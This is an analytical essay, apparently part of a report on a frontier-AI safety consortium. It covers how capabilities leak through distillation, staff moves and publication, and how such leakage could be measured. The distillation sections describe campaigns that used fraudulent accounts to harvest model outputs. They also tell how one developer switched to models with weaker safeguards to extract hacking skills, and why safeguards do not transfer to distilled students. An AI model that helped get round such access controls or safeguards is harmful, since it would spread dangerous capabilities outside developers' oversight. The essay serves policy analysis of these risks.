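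Text is enough because a language model learns by predicting the next word. Let p(w) be the probability that the teacher writes the word w next, and q(w) the probability that the student gives to the same word. Training on the teacher's text penalises the student by −log q(w) for each word the teacher wrote. Since the teacher writes w with probability p(w), the average penalty over many examples is

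−Σ p(w) log q(w).

A student model trained only on the teacher's text minimises the same quantity as one trained on the teacher's probabilities. That quantity is lowest when the student's probabilities, q, equal the teacher's, p, so both students have the same target. The student trained on text needs more examples to reach it, because each example gives a single word rather than the whole set of probabilities.

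Frontier developers have no stronger model to copy. They rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Hindustan Times, American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 10,000 words each time, it writes 10 million words for each success. A developer that buys the solution can train a student model on those 10,000 words, each of which shows the student what to write next.

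The student's developer can also use the teacher without copying its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data and to grade the student's attempts. Good grading matters most for long tasks, such as translating a large program into another programming language, where a weak model can't check whether the result is right.

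Toner points out that distillation can't copy a model wholesale, since the buyer never gets the teacher's parameters. Lambert adds that the best models still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. The student has to generate its own attempts during this training, which takes most of the computing, and another model's outputs can't replace them. Researchers have also seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse, for reasons they often can't predict.

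### What students gain

The best-known public example of distillation used R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as the teacher for several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME (a demanding high-school mathematics competition), MATH (mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

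| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model gets 91% of its teacher's score on AIME, and the smallest gets 36%. On MATH, which is easier, even the smallest gets 86%. Small students can therefore learn the easier skills, but they learn much less of the teacher's ability to solve hard problems.

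These scores don't show how well the student models performed before they trained on R1's outputs. Hindustan Times reports a before-and-after comparison from a study published in July. A small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

Epoch AI, a research group, also estimated how much computing power distillation saves. On GPQA, the R1 students matched ordinary models pretrained with several times as much computing power, and on MATH they matched models pretrained with at least 100 times as much. Gains that differ so much between two tests are a poor guide to general ability, so Epoch looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much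 data. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models tend to be weaker at recalling facts.

Epoch tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If Epoch is right, distillation narrows a gap of that size without closing it. But the evidence is thin, and much of it comes from companies that distilled their own models, which they could use without restriction.

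### Authorised and unauthorised use

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers build custom versions of its models. Academics often train models on the outputs of commercial ones, and Toner writes that people largely accept this as long as the resulting model doesn't compete with the original.

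The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial distillation as often involving covert or indirect access and a breach of the developer's terms of use. CNAS defines it more narrowly, as unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or a firm under its jurisdiction. That definition suits national security policy, but it is too narrow for judging whether a consortium can last, because an American start-up that distilled a member's model without permission would also be an outsider benefiting from the members' work.

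OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Breaking these rules is mainly a breach of contract, and distillation itself isn't illegal. Toner thinks recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could perhaps count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on capabilities built by OpenAI and other American developers, TechInformed reported. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically.

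Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The three developers mostly targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

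Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives much larger numbers. The daily averages in the table assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
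| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

At that rate, DeepSeek needed little more than four hours in July to match everything Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of the results for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already harvested. The exchange counts could also be too low, because they leave out campaigns Anthropic didn't notice and transcripts that developers bought from others. The Chinese company SenseTime, for example, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

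Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these firms and supports export controls on chips for China. But evidence from Chinese sources also shows that distillation from American models is common. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

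These documents show open use on a small scale. The evidence for the covert campaigns with millions of exchanges still comes mainly from the American companies.

### How much Chinese progress depends on it

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official cited by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

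The US official also said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor.

Lambert doubted in February that distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' later-stage training. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible but took the other two campaigns more seriously, estimating that they had yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. By comparison, the set of worked examples used to train Olmo 3 contained 20 billion. The September figures weaken his point about DeepSeek, but not his argument that a student model still needs its own reinforcement learning,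 which Chinese developers do well.

CNAS argues that the distillation campaigns are themselves evidence that distillation is worthwhile, because otherwise these firms would be making a remarkable strategic error in a cutthroat market. This is a good reason to think distillation is worth more than it costs. But it costs far less than training a frontier model, so even a modest benefit would justify it.

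Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be easy to distil, but their developers may instead have put more effort into those subjects because they are useful.

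Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, according to Hindustan Times, which cited the Chinese technology blog LatePost. He reportedly argued that distillation could keep closing the gap with the frontier but would make it difficult to overtake, and acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind. This suggests that distillation matters to firms that want to keep up, though ByteDance might have fallen behind for other reasons. ByteDance can afford to wait because, unlike many of its Chinese competitors, it earns money from other businesses.

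### How developers limit the leak

Developers try to make their models' outputs less useful for training other models. The models' reasoning is the most valuable part of the output, so OpenAI and Anthropic no longer show it in full. Claude gives customers a summary instead, and Anthropic has made it harder to move the protected reasoning from one account or conversation to another.

Developers also look for signs of large-scale harvesting. Anthropic uses automatic filters to detect extraction attempts, closes accounts and asks some users to prove their identity. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes a passage describing a milder measure for Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. When its filters classify a request as distillation, a weaker model answers it, and Anthropic tells the user.

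Developers can also use pricing against distillation. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests it blocks, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Blocked requests used to be free, so a distiller could keep trying at no cost.

Early results look good. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. That means distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, as The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported. OpenAI had testers try to recover its models' hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk.

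Even a 99% fall could leave a useful amount of data. The five companies in the September table made about 190 million exchanges, so losing 99% would leave them with 1.9 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its small model. The comparison is rough, because the reported fall applies to reasoning and many of the remaining exchanges might contain only answers. Still, matching a frontier model in every area takes far more data than teaching a small model mathematics, so the loss should hurt a firm trying to keep up with the frontier.

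Anthropic predicts that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards", according to ChinaTalk, and Clubic reports that the company doesn't know how long they will hold. Hiding the reasoning protects maths problems well, because the answer may be a single number, but it protects code less well, because a customer who pays for a program has to receive it. ChinaTalk points out that the code a model writes and most of its actions on a customer's computer stay visible. A competitor can test the code, keep what works and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

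The defences cost money too. Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Hindustan Times puts the possible loss at about 5 to 7% of revenue. The burden on legitimate customers is smaller. Anthropic says the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, but several software developers had to change their products to fit the new restrictions.

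In a consortium, these costs create a free-rider problem. A member that blocks distillers bears the lost revenue alone, while all members benefit when outsiders learn less. A member with looser rules might also gain the paying customers that the others turn away.

A developer could stop this leak completely by not selling access to a model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 model, which the general public can't use. But Lambert thinks no leading developer will stop selling access to its models soon, because too much of its business depends on those sales.

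### Whether safeguards survive

This leak is more dangerous if the student model learns its teacher's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards, and in September that Claude's safeguards do not transfer.

Training a student model on another model's text cannot reproduce safeguards that are separate from that model, such as filters that check requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. The student's developer would have to build its own. If it releases the student's weights publicly, people can run the student on their own computers without any such checks.

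A student model can learn to refuse dangerous requests by imitating the original model's refusals, since those are text. But it learns only from the examples its developer keeps. A developer who wants programming skills will send mostly harmless programming tasks, which produce few refusals, and has little reason to keep the ones that occur. A developer who wanted a cautious student could collect refusals deliberately. In the campaign Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics. The restraint a developer chooses to copy may therefore have little to do with preventing weapons or cyberattacks.

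Dangerous skills, by contrast, may transfer even when nobody tries to extract them. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject. General reasoning ability seems to carry over from one field to another. This is the worst combination for a safety consortium, since capability know-how leaks to outsiders while much of the safety know-how stays behind. Leaks made outsiders safer in the earlier worked example, but distillation could make them more dangerous.

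Anthropic's main example is GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu. Before its release, Zhipu used leading American models to solve hacking exercises and trained on the results. According to The Tribune, a US government centre that tests AI models later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. That ranking doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from distillation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict AI models further. If Zhipu would have built an equally capable model without distillation a few months later, and with no better safeguards, distillation only made the danger arrive sooner, though those months can matter to people who need to repair vulnerable software.

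Missing safeguards are also partly the choice of the student's developer, who can still add safety training and filters after distillation. Published safety research could help with this. Distillation makes the skills easier to acquire but leaves the developer to do the safety work, which an outsider in a hurry may not want to do. Other firms can then distil the student, as CNAS expects Chinese developers to do with one another's models, and the original developer has no control over the later copies.

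A teacher model's safeguards can limit what a student model learns from it. Zhipu first tried to distil hacking skills from Fable but gave up because Fable's protections against misuse in cyberattacks spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model because its employees judged that both had weaker safeguards. Even if competitors work together to detect such campaigns, strong safeguards at one company do little good while another sells a comparable model with weaker ones.

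## Leakage through staff moves, published papers and released models

A developer that stopped selling access to its models would end distillation, but it would still lose know-how when employees left or it published research. Even launching a product helps competitors by showing them what is possible.

### What a departing researcher knows

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, distinguishes the formal idea behind an innovation from tacit knowledge, the skill and experience that people need to make the idea work. Anyone can write down a formal idea and send it around the world at almost no cost. Tacit knowledge passes mainly between people who work near one another, so a company that wants it usually has to hire someone who has it.

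A paper on training a large model may list the final settings, but an engineer who has trained one also knows the early signs that a run is going wrong and which setting to change first.

Departing researchers also know what failed, which companies rarely publish. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 changes to its training method at $5 million each, and two of them work. A competitor that reads a paper about those two can copy them, but may then spend up to $90 million testing the 18 that failed as it looks for further improvements. A researcher who changes jobs can name all 18 from memory. Such knowledge is valuable because, according to Epoch AI, developers use most of their computing power for experiments. But it goes out of date, since an idea that failed on last year's model may work on a larger one.

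### Paying people who hold secrets

If employees can profit from what they know by leaving, an employer may have to pay them to stay. Pakes and Nitzan (1982), in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel*, worked out what contract the employer should offer.

In their model, a firm hires a scientist for a research project. At the end, the scientist knows the result as well as the firm does and can stay, take an ordinary job elsewhere, or use the result in a rival business. Let f be the firm's revenue from the result if the scientist stays. A scientist who leaves for a rival takes a fraction α of that revenue but has to pay a set-up cost c, and so gains

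αf − c

on top of an ordinary wage. The firm loses αf, which is more than the scientist gains, so it can always afford a bonus that is large enough to prevent the departure. Pakes and Nitzan recommend stock options, because their value rises with the value of the secret. A scientist who expects the bonus will accept a lower wage at the start, so in the simplest case the secret costs the firm nothing.

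In the following example, the scientist could earn $1 million per period elsewhere. The project has a one-in-four chance of success and earns nothing if it fails. The value of α is 0.3 and c is $1 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Smaller project | Larger project |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if the project succeeds | 10 | 40 |
| Gain from leaving after a success | 2 | 11 |
| Starting wage that would offset the expected bonus | 0.5 | −1.75 |
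| Lowest starting wage the firm can pay | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scientist's expected pay over both periods | 2 | 3.75 |

In the larger project, the scientist would have to pay the firm $1.75 million to start work. If the firm can't demand that, the secret raises the scientist's expected pay well above the $2 million available elsewhere. This could be one reason some AI researchers earn so much, though their skills are also scarce.

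Nobody in the model leaves until a scientist can also take revenue from companies other than the employer. Suppose that after a success in the smaller project, a departing scientist could take another $2 million from other companies. Leaving would then be worth 3 + 2 − 1 = $4 million to the scientist but would cost the employer only $3 million, so the employer would let the scientist go. Pakes and Nitzan find that employers can benefit from such opportunities, because scientists who expect to profit later will work for less at first.

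This calculation changes if the other companies belong to the same consortium. The members together would lose $5 million, so keeping the scientist would be worth $4 million to them. The employer won't pay that much alone, because the other members would get part of the benefit. Members therefore spend less on retention than would be best for the group, and an agreement among them to restrict hiring could break antitrust law.

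Pakes and Nitzan also assume that scientists care only about money. Stock options may do little to keep a researcher who wants to leave over a disagreement about safety.

### Non-compete clauses

Employers can also restrict departures by contract. A non-disclosure agreement forbids former employees from revealing secrets, but a company can rarely tell whether they are complying. A non-compete clause forbids them from working for a competitor for a certain time, and compliance is much easier to check. In *Non-compete Agreements*, Marx and Fleming report that nearly half the engineers in one survey had been asked to sign one, and that the restriction typically lasted one or two years.

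California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since the 1870s, while Massachusetts enforced them when Gilson was writing. He argued that this helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. Silicon Valley engineers moved freely between companies and start-ups and took their know-how with them. Each employer might have preferred to hire other companies' engineers while restricting its own from leaving, but none could enforce a non-compete clause.

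Patent data fit part of this account. Patents cite earlier patents, so citations give a rough record of who learned from whom. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, studied citations of important semiconductor patents and the job changes of major patent holders. They found that know-how stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. But Silicon Valley differs from other places in many ways, so a comparison of regions can't show how much the law contributed.

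Michigan provided a better test. It had banned non-compete clauses in 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a reform of antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) compared inventors in Michigan with inventors in ten states that still didn't enforce the clauses. If mobility changed in Michigan but not in the other states, the repeal was the likely cause.

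Marx and Fleming followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in these states before the repeal. They counted a change of employer when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company in the same state, and found 27,478 changes. Mobility in Michigan didn't fall in absolute terms after 1985, but they estimate that it fell 8.1% relative to the other states. Inventors with highly specialised skills were twice as likely to stay with their employers once the clauses became enforceable.

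The method misses people who changed jobs and never patented again. The troubles of Michigan's car industry could also have affected the result, although it held when the researchers allowed for them. An 8% drop is modest, but the effect on frontier AI researchers might be larger because their skills are so specialised.

But job changes don't always spread secrets. *Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill and Freiberg, reports an experiment in which two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters and randomly varied the non-compete terms. Removing the clause raised mobility between competing employers by 30 to 57%, but the researchers found no sign that more information leaked and could rule out even small effects. Freelance recruiters on short contracts probably know much less that is useful to a competitor than someone who has trained a frontier model. Still, the result suggests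 that the number of job changes may be a poor measure of leakage.

By the end of a one-year non-compete, much of a researcher's knowledge would be obsolete, since Amodei puts the usual gap between American developers at a few months at most. But a consortium couldn't impose one in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Marx and Fleming cite evidence that companies spend less on research in states that enforce non-competes, and that productive inventors leave those states. Non-competes would also prevent one of the few kinds of leak a safety consortium should welcome, when safety researchers take their skills to an outsider.

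### Hiring between AI companies

Higher pay generally draws researchers to the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that early-career research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and leading companies also hire from universities.

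People also move from leading developers to followers, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. Even if the leaders gain more people than they lose, they may lose more know-how than they gain, because one researcher who has worked on the best model may help a follower more than several newcomers help a leader.

### The limits of trade-secret law

Where companies can't use non-competes, they can still sue over stolen secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, sued OpenAI in September 2025. xAI alleged that eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material.

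Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to staff departures but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She let xAI amend its complaint, and the new version focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, one of the departed engineers, had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted the secrets of xAI's Grok 4 model because OpenAI lagged in reinforcement learning.

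On 15 June, Lin dismissed the suit again, this time with prejudice, so xAI can't refile it. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past work and that doing so doesn't show OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. A separate suit by xAI against Li, who denies wrongdoing, and an FBI investigation were still under way at the time, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

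The court found the allegations insufficient even if true, so it didn't decide whether any know-how had reached OpenAI. Its reasoning still matters for other developers because California courts reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which some other American courts accept. Under that doctrine, a company can sue because a former employee's new job will inevitably involve using its secrets. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that a company in California has to show that the defendant actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret. Gilson warned in 1999 that inevitable disclosure could turn trade-secret law into a non-compete clause imposed by judges.

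Even a stronger complaint would have been hard to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* examines how xAI could have shown that a particular stolen file or method influenced a frontier model. A finished model's parameters don't normally show who thought of the training method, and a competitor might have discovered it independently. The law therefore works best against someone who copies files and leaves evidence of it, and it gives a consortium little protection when people leave and use what they remember.

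### What competitors learn from a product

Competitors can sometimes reconstruct an innovation without hiring anyone who worked on it. For example, a small academic team nearly matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI. The team's model was called RoseTTAFold.

The academics knew that AlphaFold 2 compared related protein sequences using attention, a technique for finding which parts of an input matter to one another. They also knew that it predicted the structure directly, using a component that handled rotations of the protein consistently. They didn't know the detailed architecture, the error measures that guided training or DeepMind's other training innovations. DeepMind published these details in July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

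| | AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Average match between predicted and real shapes | 90.2% | 80.3% |
| Estimated operations used in training | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

The outline was therefore enough for a skilled team to reproduce most of the performance. The remaining gap of about 10 points doesn't measure the value of the missing details exactly, because RoseTTAFold also used only about half as much computing power. Not every team would have done so well with the same hints. This one already had extensive experience in modelling proteins, which gave it the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal thought firms need to learn from others.

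Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, but kept most details of the method secret. Several competitors had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the basic method.

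These dates probably make copying look faster than it was. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and competitors may already have been working on similar ideas. But an announcement can speed up existing work.

A competitor's product can make an idea worth trying even if it reveals nothing about the method except that it seems to work. Suppose a laboratory thinks an idea has a 20% chance of working, would cost $50 million to try, and would be worth $150 million if it succeeded. The expected return is $30 million, less than the cost, so the laboratory spends its money on something else. Then a competitor releases a product that seems to depend on the idea. If the laboratory now puts its own chance of success at 60%, the expected return rises to $90 million and the project is worth trying.

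A system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities, tests and risks, can have the same effect. It can also reveal part of the method, as can the warnings members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange.

A company that learns a new method still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood the method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would move further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy what other developers have found. Epoch therefore doubts that replication can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

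### Know-how also flows to the leaders

When a developer releases an open-weight model, competitors can study its architecture, measure its behaviour and build on its parameters. They don't automatically get its training data or learn which experiments failed, but many developers also publish a technical paper. The developer can't take the model back once people have downloaded it.

The leading companies can learn from these releases as easily as anyone else. DeepSeek published a training method called GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to the same problem and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO saves computing power because it doesn't need the second model that older methods often used to estimate how well an answer should score. DeepSeek also published a technique called MLA, which saves memory by compressing the data a model stores about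 earlier text. American developers can use either idea without distilling DeepSeek's models or hiring its staff.

A discovery that everyone can use doesn't help an outsider catch up with the leader. If the leader has ten times as much computing power and a published method makes both twice as efficient, the leader's advantage is still tenfold. It may grow, because some innovations work better at larger scale. Epoch gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

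Measuring only what outsiders take from members therefore exaggerates how much of their competitive advantage members lose, but it doesn't exaggerate the danger in the same way. If a shared method makes everyone twice as efficient, an outsider reaches a dangerous level of capability sooner, even if it remains just as far behind the leaders. Members of a pacing agreement would then have less time to prepare safeguards.

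How much know-how reaches the leaders also depends on choices that outsiders can reverse. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing many others. Baidu moved in the opposite direction and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. If the most capable outsiders stopped publishing, members would lose a source of ideas and know less about how close their competitors were.

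### Openness, secrecy and safety research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that the effects of a developer's openness depend on whether it is open about its source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably still good, but openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten the race between developers just as advanced AI arrives.

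A tighter race is dangerous because safety work takes time. A developer that is six months ahead can spend four months on extra tests and still be first. If its publications have helped a competitor cut the lead to two months, the same tests would put it two months behind, and it might skip them even though it values safety as much as before.

Under Bostrom's distinction, developers would publish safety work and protect the rest, but many results belong to both categories. For example, a method for checking whether each step in a model's reasoning is sound could help a safety team catch a model that hides a false step to reach a harmful conclusion. Another team could use it during training to reward sound steps and build a stronger model. The developer therefore can't share the safeguard with outsiders without also giving them a way to build stronger models.

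Secrecy also makes safety research harder inside and outside the consortium. For instance, developers hide their models' reasoning from customers to prevent distillation, which also keeps independent researchers from checking that text for deception or other faults. Consortium members may find it harder to check one another's promises. When a company doesn't publish how it tested a safeguard, fewer people can notice if the test was too easy.

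Publishing makes most sense when a result would help an outsider much more with safety than with capabilities, and when the outsider is likely to use it. A fix for a known jailbreak will often qualify once developers have had time to install it, but a detailed account of how to bring out a new hacking ability in a model usually won't. For results in between, a developer can give the details to an independent evaluator in confidence and publish only the conclusions, provided its safety staff are free to talk to the evaluator.

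Suppose a safety researcher tells an outside evaluator about a worrying test result from an unreleased model, and the company dismisses the researcher for mishandling sensitive information. The researcher replies that keeping the evaluator informed was part of the job.

A developer has a legitimate reason to control what its staff tell outside evaluators, since a description of an unreleased model could help a competitor if it leaked. But evaluators can't do their work properly if employees are afraid to tell them about problems. The developer could reduce both risks by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on what staff may share and who can quickly approve anything else. If the limits are unclear, cautious employees are likely to withhold more than the company needs them to, possibly including information about safety.

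## Measuring how much leaks

Members of a consortium need to know how much know-how they lose through distillation, hiring and published work, because the amount affects how many firms will join and how long members can hold back. Nobody has measured it directly. Most estimates start from the lag, which is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and the follower matching it.

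### Why a short lag proves little

A short lag between leader and follower may mean that a lot of know-how leaks, that the follower does strong work of its own, or that both buy from the same suppliers. The table shows three hypothetical followers, with all figures in months.

| Situation | Lag without any help | Gained from leaks | Gained from shared suppliers | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
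| Heavy leakage | 13 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Strong independent work | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Shared suppliers | 11 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

If all leaks stopped, the lag would grow to 13 months in the first situation and to only 8 in the other two. An observer who sees only the seven-month lag can't tell which situation is real. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More observations of the lag wouldn't solve it, because nobody observes the same follower without leaks.

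The suppliers in the example have real counterparts. According to ChinaTalk, frontier developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises), and vendors often sell them to others months later for far less. Followers therefore benefit from the leaders' spending, which helped to create these products, but a leader couldn't prevent this by guarding its own models and staff.

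The same problem affects arguments about how steady the lag is. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* points out that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and considers a regular cycle of distillation and release a better explanation than independent innovation. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to a gap in computing power that hasn't changed much. Both explanations fit, since a follower could stay a few months behind either by copying each new model or by increasing its computing power as fast as the leader does. Brookings thinks distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese developers have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

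### How economists measure spillovers

Economists have traced spillovers through patent citations, a method that doesn't depend on the lag. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, tested whether inventors learn more from people nearby. They collected patents that cited an earlier patent, and matched each with a control, a patent from the same technology class and about the same date that didn't cite the earlier patent. Without controls, Californian chip patents might seem to cite their neighbours a lot just because so many chipmakers are in California. The citing patents came from the same metropolitan area as the earlier patent more often than the controls did.

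Later work weakened this result. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) found that the local effect within the United States largely disappeared when they chose control patents from narrower technology classes. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006) found that patent examiners had added 63% of the citations on the average patent, so inventors may never have seen much of the work their patents cite.

Citations would reveal even less about AI laboratories, which keep many of their training methods as trade secrets. Patent offices usually publish applications only after 18 months, by which time a competitor may have copied a method and replaced it. A citation can show that know-how spread, but not how many months of work it saved.

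Surveys can cover secrets too. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American manufacturers about how soon their rivals learned of new technology. Rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a product or process within 12 to 18 months, and about how it worked in detail within about a year of its development. But a company can only report the leaks it has noticed, and a rival that knows how something works may still be unable to make it. Most estimates of the American lead in AI are also shorter than a year, so a survey of AI companies would have to measure the time to a leak in weeks.

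Cassiman and Veugelers (2002), in *R&D Cooperation and Spillovers*, measured the know-how that comes in separately from the know-how that gets out. In the survey they used, Belgian manufacturers rated how important public sources, such as patents and conferences, were to their innovation, and how well secrecy, legal protection and a head start protected their own results. Firms that learned more from public sources were more likely to cooperate on research, as were firms that protected their results better. The second finding suggests that control over leaks helps cooperation begin.

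Such ratings can't be converted into dollars or months, and one manager's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. There are also too few frontier developers for reliable statistics, and they would have reasons to distort their answers. American companies that want protection from distillation benefit from reporting large losses, while Chinese companies accused of it have an incentive to say they learned little.

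*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) addresses another difficulty in measuring leaks. A competitor's research can help a firm by creating knowledge the firm can use, and hurt it by improving the competitor's products. If the two effects cancel out, a simple comparison will show no spillover even when a lot of knowledge leaks.

They therefore measured how close firms were in two ways. Two firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the market if they sell in the same industries. For each firm, the study adds up everyone else's accumulated research twice:

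knowledge pool = Σ (closeness in technology × other firm's research)

rivalry pool = Σ (closeness in the market × other firm's research).

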